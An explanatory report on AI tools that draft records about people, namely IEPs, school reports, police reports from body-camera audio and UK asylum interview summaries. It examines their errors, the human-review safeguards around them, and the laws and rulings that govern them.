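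For the Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025), law students at Georgetown University looked for invented details by entering short descriptions of imaginary pupils into public demonstrations of two IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. For pupils with autism, MagicSchool added problems with social communication, sensory input and transitions that were not in the description. When two descriptions differed only in gender, it listed strengths in technology and science for the boy but not for the girl. Playground IEP sometimes filled in missing details, in one case writing "Let's assume the grade level is 5th grade".

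A teacher would probably notice that assumption, or the plan that called an unnamed 16-year-old "Jordan". The sensory problems are harder to catch because many autistic children have them, so a sentence about them looks right even in the plan of a child who does not. An experienced teacher who expects such problems could be more likely to accept the sentence.

The students also entered identical descriptions many times and never got the same plan twice. For a Jewish boy or girl with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, one plan included a quiet space for prayer, while another included a monthly group to explore Jewish traditions. A reviewer who saw only one plan would not know from reading it that the other existed. The lab published examples rather than a rate. A teacher who entered a full assessment instead of a few lines would also leave the tool fewer details to fill in.

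Human-written IEPs can be generic as well. Olivia Coleman, a researcher at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 IEPs written before consumer AI tools arrived. Coleman told Blad that repeated wording often shows which plans came from the same teacher. Older software offers ready-made goals in drop-down menus. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) quotes the special education lawyer Perry Zirkel, who sees many of the same benefits and drawbacks in AI as in that software. Goals from a menu look generic because the menu offers everyone the same ones, but a language model can make an assumption about a child sound like an observation.

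Georgia tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as individualized education programs (IEPs), but a California district has approved several AI tools. Mary Acebu, a special education teacher there, built chatbots that help draft goals, a task that used to take about 45 minutes per pupil. Acebu told NPR that the final step is "double-checking everything".

### What it would take to measure the errors

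No published study appears to give an error rate for AI-drafted school reports, EHC plans or IEPs, or to show how often the people who check them catch the errors.

An audit in UK classrooms shows that schools can collect such data. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI model that drafted messages to pupils during lessons, and flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts (0.1%). One of the five included a question about whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. The low rate is encouraging for tutoring, but it can't be applied to a page about a child's year because it counts only the errors that tutors noticed in short messages.

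Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, propose counting how many parts of an AI-drafted plan experts accept word for word and how many they correct. An error that the expert misses counts in the tool's favour. They also score finished plans by how closely their meaning matches a reference text. On ten test cases their model scored 0.779, where 1 would be a perfect match. A plan with one wrong number could score almost as well as a correct one. The interviews were synthetic, so the test did not cover errors about real children.

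Researchers studying school reports would need to gather evidence before the teacher sees the draft, because the draft could change what the teacher remembers. They could ask the teacher fixed questions about each pupil and copy the markbook and the attendance and behaviour records. The tool would then write a draft from the teacher's usual notes. The researchers would split it into claims, as in the table about Sam, and label each one true, false or impossible to settle. Comparing the draft with the approved report would show how many false claims the teacher caught. Pupils and parents could then read the approved version and mark any errors that both the teacher and the researchers had missed.

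The study would also need reports that teachers wrote without AI, for pupils chosen at random. If 5% of those contained a false claim, compared with 10% of the AI-assisted ones, about 430 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more reports if many came from the same teachers, since one careless reviewer could affect dozens of them.

EHC plans would be easier to study because councils already hold the professionals' reports and the final plans, and would only have to keep the AI drafts as well. An auditor could check every statement in a few hundred drafts against the reports, then see which errors remained in the final plans. To find omissions, the auditor would have to list each child's needs from the reports before reading the plan.

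## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers who wear body cameras already record evidence that can be used to audit their reports, while schools would have to gather it specially to audit a report on a child. Several companies sell software that turns body-camera recordings into written reports. The best known is Draft One from Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and body cameras. According to Axon's own figures, cited in *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, 600 American police departments have used Draft One to produce 600,000 reports.

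A false claim in one of these reports can help put someone in jail. The California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on the police report when they file a case.

### From the recording to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers use the software to draft reports. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and the software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The officer can also speak or type extra details. A language model then writes the narrative. The officer inserts it into the report, edits it, types their name under a statement that it is accurate, and submits it.

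Draft One uses only the audio, so a draft leaves out anything nobody said aloud unless the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe what they see as they go and to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This should help in noisy places, but if an officer repeats a statement wrongly, the incorrect version may be the easiest to hear on the recording.

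Axon says in its 2025 product card, *Draft One*, that "Creativity is turned off to prevent speculation or embellishment". This presumably refers to a setting that makes the model choose more predictable words, which can't stop it from misreading a transcript or repeating a mistake in one. A detective in Oklahoma City went further and said that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 524* (2025), rejects this claim because the software writes a new narrative and may combine unrelated remarks. A doctor had told the committee about an AI tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

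Officers can check a draft against better evidence than most of the reviewers in earlier sections had, because the transcript and the recording appear beside the text. However, when a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can read transcripts and use Draft One but can't play the recordings until an administrator allows it. An officer without that permission could check the draft only against the transcript, which would contain the same misheard words.

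### What each safeguard checks

Draft One has four features meant to make officers review the text. Two are always on, and departments choose whether to use the other two. A white paper by the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, calls the product's protections "purported safeguards", and each is weaker evidence that an officer reviewed the text than it seems.

Where the audio lacks a detail that a report needs, the software inserts a bracketed instruction. In a sample traffic stop in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), one instruction is to insert any safety advice given to the driver. The software rejects a report that still contains one of these brackets. This should prevent some inventions like those GPT-4 made when it summarised the blanked-out hospital notes. But an officer can replace or delete every bracket without reading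 the sentences between them. The brackets also don't catch transcription errors, such as "fifty" where the witness said "fifteen", because the software marks only details it recognises as missing.

The standard sign-off statement has the officer confirm that they reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Signing makes the officer answerable for the text, which may encourage care, but the software checks only that someone typed a name. Departments can change the statement's wording. In one version of the product, an officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the statement appears, so that half could reach a report without a signature. Axon told one department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

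**Minimum editing.** According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, departments can require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or can just warn those who change less. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, as does filling in a blank. At the 10% setting, an officer would have to change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Filling five blanks with eight words each should be enough, even if the officer never reads what the software wrote. An officer who reads every line and finds only one wrong name would have to correct it and then change 39 words that need no correction. Like the edit rates at Davis, the rule counts changed words without regard to their meaning.

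**Planted errors.** Departments can have the software insert absurd sentences into a draft and block the report until the officer removes them. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Of the four safeguards, only this one requires the officer to find something in the running text, so it gives the best evidence that the officer read the draft. But officers can recognize these sentences without knowing anything about the incident, so they could skim for them and delete them without checking whether the rest of the draft is accurate.

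A department could also use planted errors to measure how well its officers check drafts, if the software counted the errors they missed. Axon's list of audit-trail events includes draft requests, signatures and changes to settings, but not the number of planted errors an officer missed at first. A more useful version would plant a few plausible errors, such as a wrong time or a swapped name, and record how many the officer found. The software would then have to correct the rest before the report was submitted, and if it failed to, a deliberate falsehood would enter a police file. That risk may be a good reason to plant only obviously absurd errors, such as a mention of squirrels.

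### Which safeguards departments switched on

No complete list exists, but public records and local news reports give the settings in some places.

| Department | Known settings or rules |
|---|---|
| Summit County, Utah | Planted errors on; no use for major incidents or likely felonies |
| Heber City, Utah | Planted errors off |
| Warren, Michigan | Planted errors on; at least 10% editing |
| Phoenix, Arizona | A planted error in every draft |
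| Palm Beach County, Florida | AI disclosure required; only incidents without a criminal charge |
| Campbell, California | Standard sign-off and AI disclosure |
| Frederick, Colorado | Automatic AI disclosure used at first, then turned off |
| Lafayette, Indiana | No AI disclosure required |

Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that six deputies in Summit County, Utah, tried Draft One for 90 days with the setting that plants errors in drafts turned on. The sheriff's office considered the setting essential, but the extra reading reduced the time savings, and the office dropped the product. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, didn't know the setting existed.

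If making deputies read the draft removes much of the time saved, other departments may be saving time partly because their officers spend less time reading. Six deputies are too few to establish this, and the sheriff's office gave no figures.

In Warren, a reporter suggested that AI was doing most of the writing. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* quotes the police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, as calling that "a fair statement", though he added that officers must attest that the report represents their perspective.

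Axon also lets departments block Draft One for certain categories of incident. By default, it is unavailable for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest. These defaults exclude many of the cases most likely to reach court, but the remaining reports can still matter a great deal to the people in them. One of the reports that Palm Beach County released was about a teenager taken to hospital because of suicidal thoughts.

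### The officer who turned into a frog

In late 2025, Heber City was trying out Draft One and a cheaper rival called Code Four, which analyses video as well as sound. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* describes an AI-written report in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel said the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The software had treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident.

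The story spread widely, and its details vary. FOX 13 News does not name the tool that wrote the report. Sims, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated*, names Draft One and adds that the officer editing the report caught the error before submitting it. But Sever had told the city council a similar story about a frog in late October, before the Draft One trial began. In that version, the report came from police in West Jordan, where Sever's son-in-law works, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and a magic book granted wishes. There may have been two incidents involving different films, or one department's story may have been attributed to another.

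Either way, nobody was likely to believe the claim about the frog, so even a supervisor who had never been to the house would have caught it. But a reviewer has to know what happened to catch a plausible error.

Suppose two neighbours, Paul Reed and Martin Cole, fight over a fence. On the recording, Reed admits that he pushed Cole first, but the transcription software attributes the sentence to Cole, so the draft records the admission as Cole's. None of the four safeguards would stop this error. The draft has no blank to fill in, because the audio supplied an answer. The officer can meet the editing minimum by adding a description of the fence, delete the planted error about squirrels, and sign the report without correcting the admission. Only an officer who remembers who spoke, or plays that part of the recording, will notice the mistake.

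Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, cite an October 2026 ABC News report on an Australian test of Draft One with a past case. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage said the woman had said there were no threats. Police were looking for faults when they found this error. A busy officer might easily have missed it, since threats and guns often go together.

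Other mistakes are smaller and even harder to spot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asks what the software does when someone says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. A draft could misreport one "yeah" as agreement, or even as a confession.

Sever expects supervisors and the records department to catch faulty reports. They may well catch obvious errors, such as a frog appearing in a report, but they have no way to know whether it correctly states who pushed whom unless they also watch the footage.

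### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to give the share of AI-drafted police reports that contain a false claim, before or after review. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) comes closest. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, written with and without a drafting system, experts scored the reports written with the system significantly higher on two of six measures, one of them terminology (4.20 against 3.97). The experts rated qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence, and the published scores don't show how many statements were false. The report about Reed and Cole could have scored well on every measure.

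*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) describes tests of Whisper, the speech recogniser from the first section, on body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic, high-stakes scenes. The researchers compared two versions of Whisper, so they could not calculate a true error rate, and Axon's transcription may perform differently. Still, the transcript is probably least accurate for a violent arrest with several people shouting, which is also when the report is likely to matter most.

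There is more evidence about time, and it conflicts. In May 2026, KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* quoted Sever as saying that reports that could have taken an hour now take officers ten minutes. (KPCW discloses that it receives money from Heber City.) Users of the drafting system in the 113-pair study claimed to save about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual writing time. Axon's customer surveys suggest savings of about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, or half an hour each.

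All of these are users' own estimates. The only randomised trial the California committee knew of in July 2025, by Ian Adams and colleagues, found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports. Adams told WXYZ that the software produced reports quickly but officers then had to verify and correct them. The trial dates from 2024, and a newer version of the software might do better. Drafts may also make the work feel lighter without making it faster, as they seem to have done for the doctors at Stanford.

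Phoenix's pilot runs from October to December 2026. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists what the department will track, including overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers take to write reports. The list does not include a count of errors.

### The draft that disappeared

An EFF investigation published in July 2025, based on manuals and on records from dozens of police agencies, found that Draft One didn't save the text it generated. An officer copied the text into a report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Until recently, a department would therefore have struggled to count errors in the drafts.

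Nobody could then compare the draft with the signed report. If the department had kept the recording, a reviewer could still use it to check whether a sentence was true. But only the officer's memory could show whether the software or the officer had written a false sentence. Supervisors also couldn't see whether officers were correcting drafts or approving them unchanged. EFF points out that an officer accused of lying could blame the AI.

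Axon deliberately chose not to save the AI's drafts. At a public discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who may have to hand relevant records to the defence. Another Axon official compared the draft to the unsaved versions an officer produces in a word processor. EFF replies that a report written in a word processor has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. EFF is not neutral, since it wants police to stop using AI for reports altogether, but Axon's own explanation confirms EFF's central finding.

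The audit trail recorded only when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, and administrators had to look up these records one officer or one piece of evidence at a time. Lafayette's police told EFF they could not produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 by searching for "Draft One", because its officers had to leave the disclosure in the text. Axon produced such a list for Frederick when a journalist asked for reports.

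Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) also describes a way for the company to study officers' edits for its own purposes. A language model would compare drafts with submitted reports, remove personal information and give Axon a summary of the changes. Departments could withdraw from the programme. The document includes no results. A defendant would have learned nothing from the summaries, since they leave out the names and details of individual cases.

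Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* sets out a newer plan to learn a department's style by comparing drafts with final reports. The software looks for edits that officers make repeatedly and keeps a rule only if it fits more than 60% of the draft-report pairs. That threshold should stop the tool from learning false facts about particular people, and it separates house style from factual correction better than a simple record of acceptances would. But it also stops the tool from learning from individual factual corrections, such as when an officer fixes the name of the man who threw a punch.

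### What Axon now keeps

Axon later announced in its guide that from December 2025, American departments would be able to store the original draft. The setting is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. When it is on, the software saves the model's first draft, without any planted errors, but not the officer's edited versions.

Axon does not store the extra details that an officer speaks or types before its software writes the draft, although the audit trail shows that the officer added some. If a draft says that a person was drunk and nobody mentions drinking on the recording, the claim could have come from the officer's added details or from the model.

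A department that has both the drafts and the footage could measure how often its officers catch errors in the drafts. It could also test whether planting errors or requiring a minimum amount of editing raises that rate. These results would be more useful than a record that every officer signed.

### California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180

Axon added the feature in response to new legislation. California's SB 524 took effect in January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. The law requires every state and local police agency to have a policy that any report written wholly or partly with AI identifies each program used and carries a standard sentence stating that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with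 an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI used.

An earlier version would also have required the audit trail to show who changed a report. Legislators dropped that requirement, so a court can compare the first draft with the final report but may not be able to tell whether the officer or a supervisor made a particular change. The section sets no penalty of its own for a missing draft.

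A California department could also break the rule through its Axon retention settings. This would happen if it left draft storage off, or if it chose to delete each draft along with the recording when the report itself has to be kept longer. Axon warns departments about this mismatch in retention periods. According to Police1, the company told reporters that it was committed to complying with state and federal law.

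Utah passed its law first. According to EFF, SB 180 requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated text, and officers must certify that they checked those reports for accuracy. The important difference is that California also requires police to keep the AI draft. Without it, a Utah defence lawyer will learn that AI helped write the report about Reed and Cole, but not which parts it wrote.

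### How judges and prosecutors have responded

Two Arizona rulings in November 2026 show that a disclaimer may give a court little information. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner, had to decide whether police had enough evidence to hold a suspected drunk driver. The trooper's statement disclosed that a tool called Truleo had helped write it from the officer's own account, but the trooper had not included that account. Fenzel could not tell which allegations the AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect.

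The other case came from police in Gilbert, who had used Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge for a reason unrelated to AI, which was that the facts in the report did not support it. He allowed the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight because it included no explanation of how much the AI had contributed. Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests by default, so the department had probably changed that setting.

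In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, had raised a related concern in a footnote to an opinion on immigration agents' use of force. Body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage. The model was given so little information that it would have had to supply most of the narrative itself, as the school tool did for Sam Marsh. California's law would not have applied because it covers only state and local agencies.

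Some prosecutors have addressed AI-assisted police reports before any judge had to. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept narratives written with AI assistance, though it hoped the tools would become reliable enough. The office's concerns included confused witness names and officers added to scenes they had not attended, according to DonanımHaber. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, has only urged police to be "cautious and restrained". The prosecutor for Santa Clara County, California, suggested a disclosure in each report.

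Refusing AI-drafted reports, as King County does, removes the risk of AI errors if officers obey the rule. But it depends on officers admitting that they used AI, and it gives up any improvement AI might make to the reports. Reports that officers write themselves also contain mistakes, and no one has compared their error rate with that of AI-drafted reports.

### Whether retained drafts help the defence or the police

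Supporters of SB 524 argued mainly that it would be fairer to defendants. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors, and that everyone in a case deserves to know who wrote them. A lawyer who had the AI draft could ask an officer why they deleted a sentence that favoured the defendant, or why a threat appears in the signed report but not in the draft or on the recording.

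The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It told the Assembly committee that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to cast doubt on sound reports, even if the officer had used AI only for grammar. It also objected to the cost of storing drafts, and feared that an officer who accidentally lost one might be accused of misconduct. Its president later said that amendments had improved the bill.

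The law's final definition covers software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it should exclude ordinary spell-checkers. The law also specifies that a draft is not the officer's statement. This should make it harder for a lawyer to treat every correction as a change of story, a tactic that would punish the officers who review most carefully. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that compliance might cost more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or roughly $250 each. The public defenders wrongly told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required, when at the time it did not keep drafts.

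A stored AI draft can also protect an honest officer. If a report contains a false claim, the draft may show that the software introduced it and that the officer overlooked it rather than lied. It would expose an officer who added the claim and then blamed the software.

AI-drafted reports may mean more work for defence lawyers. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that it would be unethical for a lawyer to accept such a report without checking it, so lawyers will have to watch more footage to verify basic details. Public defenders already have too little time. Ferguson also worries that officers who read an AI's account will come to remember events that way and later testify to it in good faith. A stored draft would at least let a lawyer check whether an officer's testimony repeats the software's wording.

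Comparing the AI draft with the final report is quick, but it shows only what the officer changed. An error the officer missed appears in both, so the sentence in which Cole admits to the first push would not stand out. The lawyer would have to check the report against the recording to find it. Section 13663 requires the agency to record which footage the AI used, but not to keep that footage.

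## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

A caseworker who decides an asylum claim in the UK may never have met the applicant, whereas a police officer who checks an AI draft was present at the events it describes. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, usually records and transcribes asylum interviews, and a transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers have had an AI tool that summarises these transcripts.

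The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a small pilot of the tool. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers who used the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Because the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, the pilot did not measure how many of them caseworkers would have spotted.

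### What happened in the pilot

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts. The Home Office wanted it to help caseworkers get to know a case or remind themselves of one they had put aside. A second tool, which searches official notes on conditions in other countries, had a separate pilot.

The summarising pilot ran in two eight-week phases at the same two offices, which the Home Office chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.

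The evaluation doesn't give the number of summaries the specialists read. If they read about as many as there were logged cases, they removed about 30. The evaluation also gives no examples and doesn't separate invented statements from omissions, so the 9% is hard to compare with the error rates for AI scribes.

None of the summaries showed where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out links to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time as a result.

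The tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. These figures leave out the specialists' time. A specialist who needed 72 minutes to check one summary against the transcript would have spent about three times what the caseworker saved. Checking may be quicker, but screening every summary would save time overall only if each check took less than 23 minutes.

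Of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, 26 answered a survey about the tool. The Home Office excluded the second survey because six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey. These users had seen only summaries that a specialist had approved. Their doubts may still have been useful, since a caseworker who distrusts a summary has a reason to open the transcript.

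### What the screening hid

The screening protected the applicants in the pilot, but it also removed the errors most worth studying. After deciding those claims, the Home Office could still have mixed the rejected summaries with sound ones, given them to other caseworkers, and counted how many of the rejected ones they caught. This would have measured a detection rate without putting any applicant at risk.

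Researchers asked 11 caseworkers whether they relied on the tool too much, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of whether a tool has influenced them. In Biro's experiment, doctors trusted the drafts after missing errors in them.

The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions. Similar proportions passed with and without the tool, and the checkers did not link any of the failures to it. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and a difference would have been hard to detect because the worst summaries had been removed. Outcomes for applicants of the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but there were too few cases to test other nationalities properly.

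The pilot's screening of summaries may not have been reliable. The screeners were technical specialists, whose work includes assessing decisions and interviews. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the chief inspector of borders' report on the quality of decisions, describes how senior caseworkers check these specialists' work. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of the checks on their assessments of decisions had satisfactory results. Comparing a summary with a transcript may be easier than judging a whole decision, but the screeners could well have missed some faulty summaries.

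### A reader who was not at the interview

*Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers for the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, points out that the person who decides a claim may not be the one who held the interview. Staff turnover must make this more likely. Tuckett reports that 42% of caseworkers left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job.

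In an invented example, an applicant called Hana says on page 31 of a 50-page transcript that police searched her flat the day after a protest in 2021. The summary leaves out the search and dates the protest to 2019. The interviewer might remember the search, but a caseworker who takes over the file can learn of it only by reading page 31. The wrong year could do even more damage, because if Hana's written statement gives 2021, the caseworker may think she has changed her story and doubt the rest of it.

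The Open Rights Group opinion cites research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of long texts and handled the middle poorly. Hana mentions the search in the middle of the interview. Models also have trouble with what people imply rather than state. The Home Office has not published enough about the pilot's errors to show whether they followed these patterns.

Some errors will already be in the transcript. Many applicants speak through an interpreter, and the tool would probably repeat the interpreter's mistakes, as AI scribes did in simulated consultations. A caseworker who compared Hana's summary with her transcript line by line would not find these mistakes.

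Hana can get the transcript and the recording, but not the summary. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a blog post based on official documents, that applicants may correct the interview record. Hana would probably notice the wrong year at once, and she would certainly know about the search. The barristers consider it a missing safeguard that applicants are not shown the summary before the decision. Sharing the summary would slow the process, and Hana might need a translator or a lawyer to read it with her, but it would add a reviewer who was at the interview.

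### Does the summary replace the transcript?

The Home Office defends the tools by saying that a person decides every claim and still has the transcript. Norris, the minister then responsible, said in a written answer to Parliament (*Asylum*, 2026) that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide. A spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

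If caseworkers follow that rule, a faulty summary should do much less harm, though it could still affect how they read the transcript. Caseworkers also make mistakes without summaries. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 earned one of the top two quality scores, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. The inspectors also found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts in case files. A caseworker at the end of a 50-page transcript may have forgotten something from page 5, and a good summary would be a reminder.

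Critics doubt that caseworkers can save time if they read both the summary and the full transcript. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely materially on the summaries, which would otherwise have little point. Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes saved came from transcript review, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

That argument is persuasive but goes a little too far. People can read a story faster when they already know its outline, so skipping may not explain all the time saved. The caseworkers with summaries still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, far longer than it takes to read a short summary. But that is an average, and some caseworkers may have read every page while others barely opened the file. The opinion calls for technical measures that make caseworkers view the source, and for an audit trail of each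 step. A log of the pages opened would at least show which caseworkers never opened the transcript.

Time pressure makes it harder for caseworkers to follow a rule to read everything. In a 2025 survey of caseworkers by the inspectorate, 84% of respondents believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Tuckett also found that the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum offices was meeting its quality targets. The inspection took place before all caseworkers had the summarising tool, so it describes the working conditions into which the tool was introduced rather than the tool's effects.

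### What checks found after the rollout

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked what the Home Office was doing to stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that the tool was designed with a "human in the loop". In the pilot, specialists checked the summaries before caseworkers received them, but after the rollout they checked only a sample.

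Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, collects ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests. The group says the tool runs on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes. The replies also contain the first results from live use.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
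|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for consistency |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 22% (45 summaries) |
| Failed a second check | – | 30 of the 56 rechecked |

The second check covered summaries that had failed the first or been flagged. If the second check is treated as final, 30 of the 203 summaries (15%) were unfit for use. Nearly half of the rechecked summaries passed, so the specialists evidently disagree about what is acceptable, as the AI judges did in the Fox audit.

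The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group as calling both figures "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. These figures don't prove that the tool has got worse, because the Home Office changed the test. The new test is more lenient in one respect, since missing information was enough to remove a summary in the pilot. Illingworth reports that specialists now score each summary for relevance, which includes whether it omits the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score. Hana's summary might therefore pass even though it left out the police search, unless the specialist also decided that the omission made it useless.

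The group assumes that the Home Office produced about 70,000 summaries in four months, and so estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of them. The true number is undisclosed, and 70,000 looks too high for a department that had fewer than 50,000 cases awaiting a first decision in November 2025. But even if the tool produced only 10,000 summaries, specialists would have checked about 2% of them. A random sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but checking it doesn't help applicants whose summaries weren't sampled.

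Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If there were 10,000 summaries and 15% were bad, caseworkers could have reported 1,500. Some caseworkers probably noticed a fault, used the transcript instead and told no one, while others may not have noticed, so the number of reports doesn't show how well caseworkers review summaries.

There is also no clear evidence that the rollout has sped up decisions. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the group found that the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Changes in staffing or the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed decisions down.

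### What applicants are told, and how they could object

Illingworth quotes Anna Turley, Norris's successor, as writing in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used" when the tool summarises their interview.

The Home Office has not published the instructions it gives the model. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, upheld the department's refusal to release further material on the evaluation of its asylum AI pilots. The Home Office plans no independent audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage, but has promised updated evaluations. The chief inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for 2027, but would not confirm to WIRED that AI tools were among them.

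The barristers concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful, but they were advising a campaign group that wants the tools suspended, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. An applicant who wanted to bring a case would have to find out that a summary existed, then show that an error in it had affected the decision.

People whose claims fail can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a judge considers the case afresh. This is a real safeguard, but it is slow. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals. It also reports that immigration judges may now use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, although they must not use it for analysis and remain responsible for their judgments. If Copilot's summary for the judge also left out the search of Hana's flat, the appeal might not correct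 the mistake.

One appeal exposed what looks like an AI error, though nobody has linked it to the summarising tool. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state news agency's account of a Guardian article, describes a woman who had fled an abusive forced marriage in Morocco with her child. The Home Office refused her asylum, citing an official policy note as evidence that she would be safe in Morocco. On appeal, the judge could find no such note, and the Home Office team responsible for these notes could not confirm that it had ever existed. The judge also saw signs of AI use in the original decision. The error came to light because the refusal cited a document that people could look for. If a caseworker refused Hana because her summary gave the wrong year, the letter might say only that her account was inconsistent.

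## Legal duties of accuracy, correction and human oversight

Hana can't ask the Home Office to correct a summary she doesn't know exists. But if Leo Marsh's mother asked for her son's file and found the exclusion he never served, data protection law in the UK and the EU would give her a right to have the record corrected. Other rules, on automated decisions and high-risk AI, require a human to have real control over what a machine produces, but it is less clear that they cover a tool that only writes drafts.

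### How Leo's mother could correct the record

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers most information that organisations hold about identifiable people. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Police investigations come under separate but similar rules. Article 5 of both versions requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For Leo's file, that would normally be the nurse's employer, not the nurse or the scribe's supplier.

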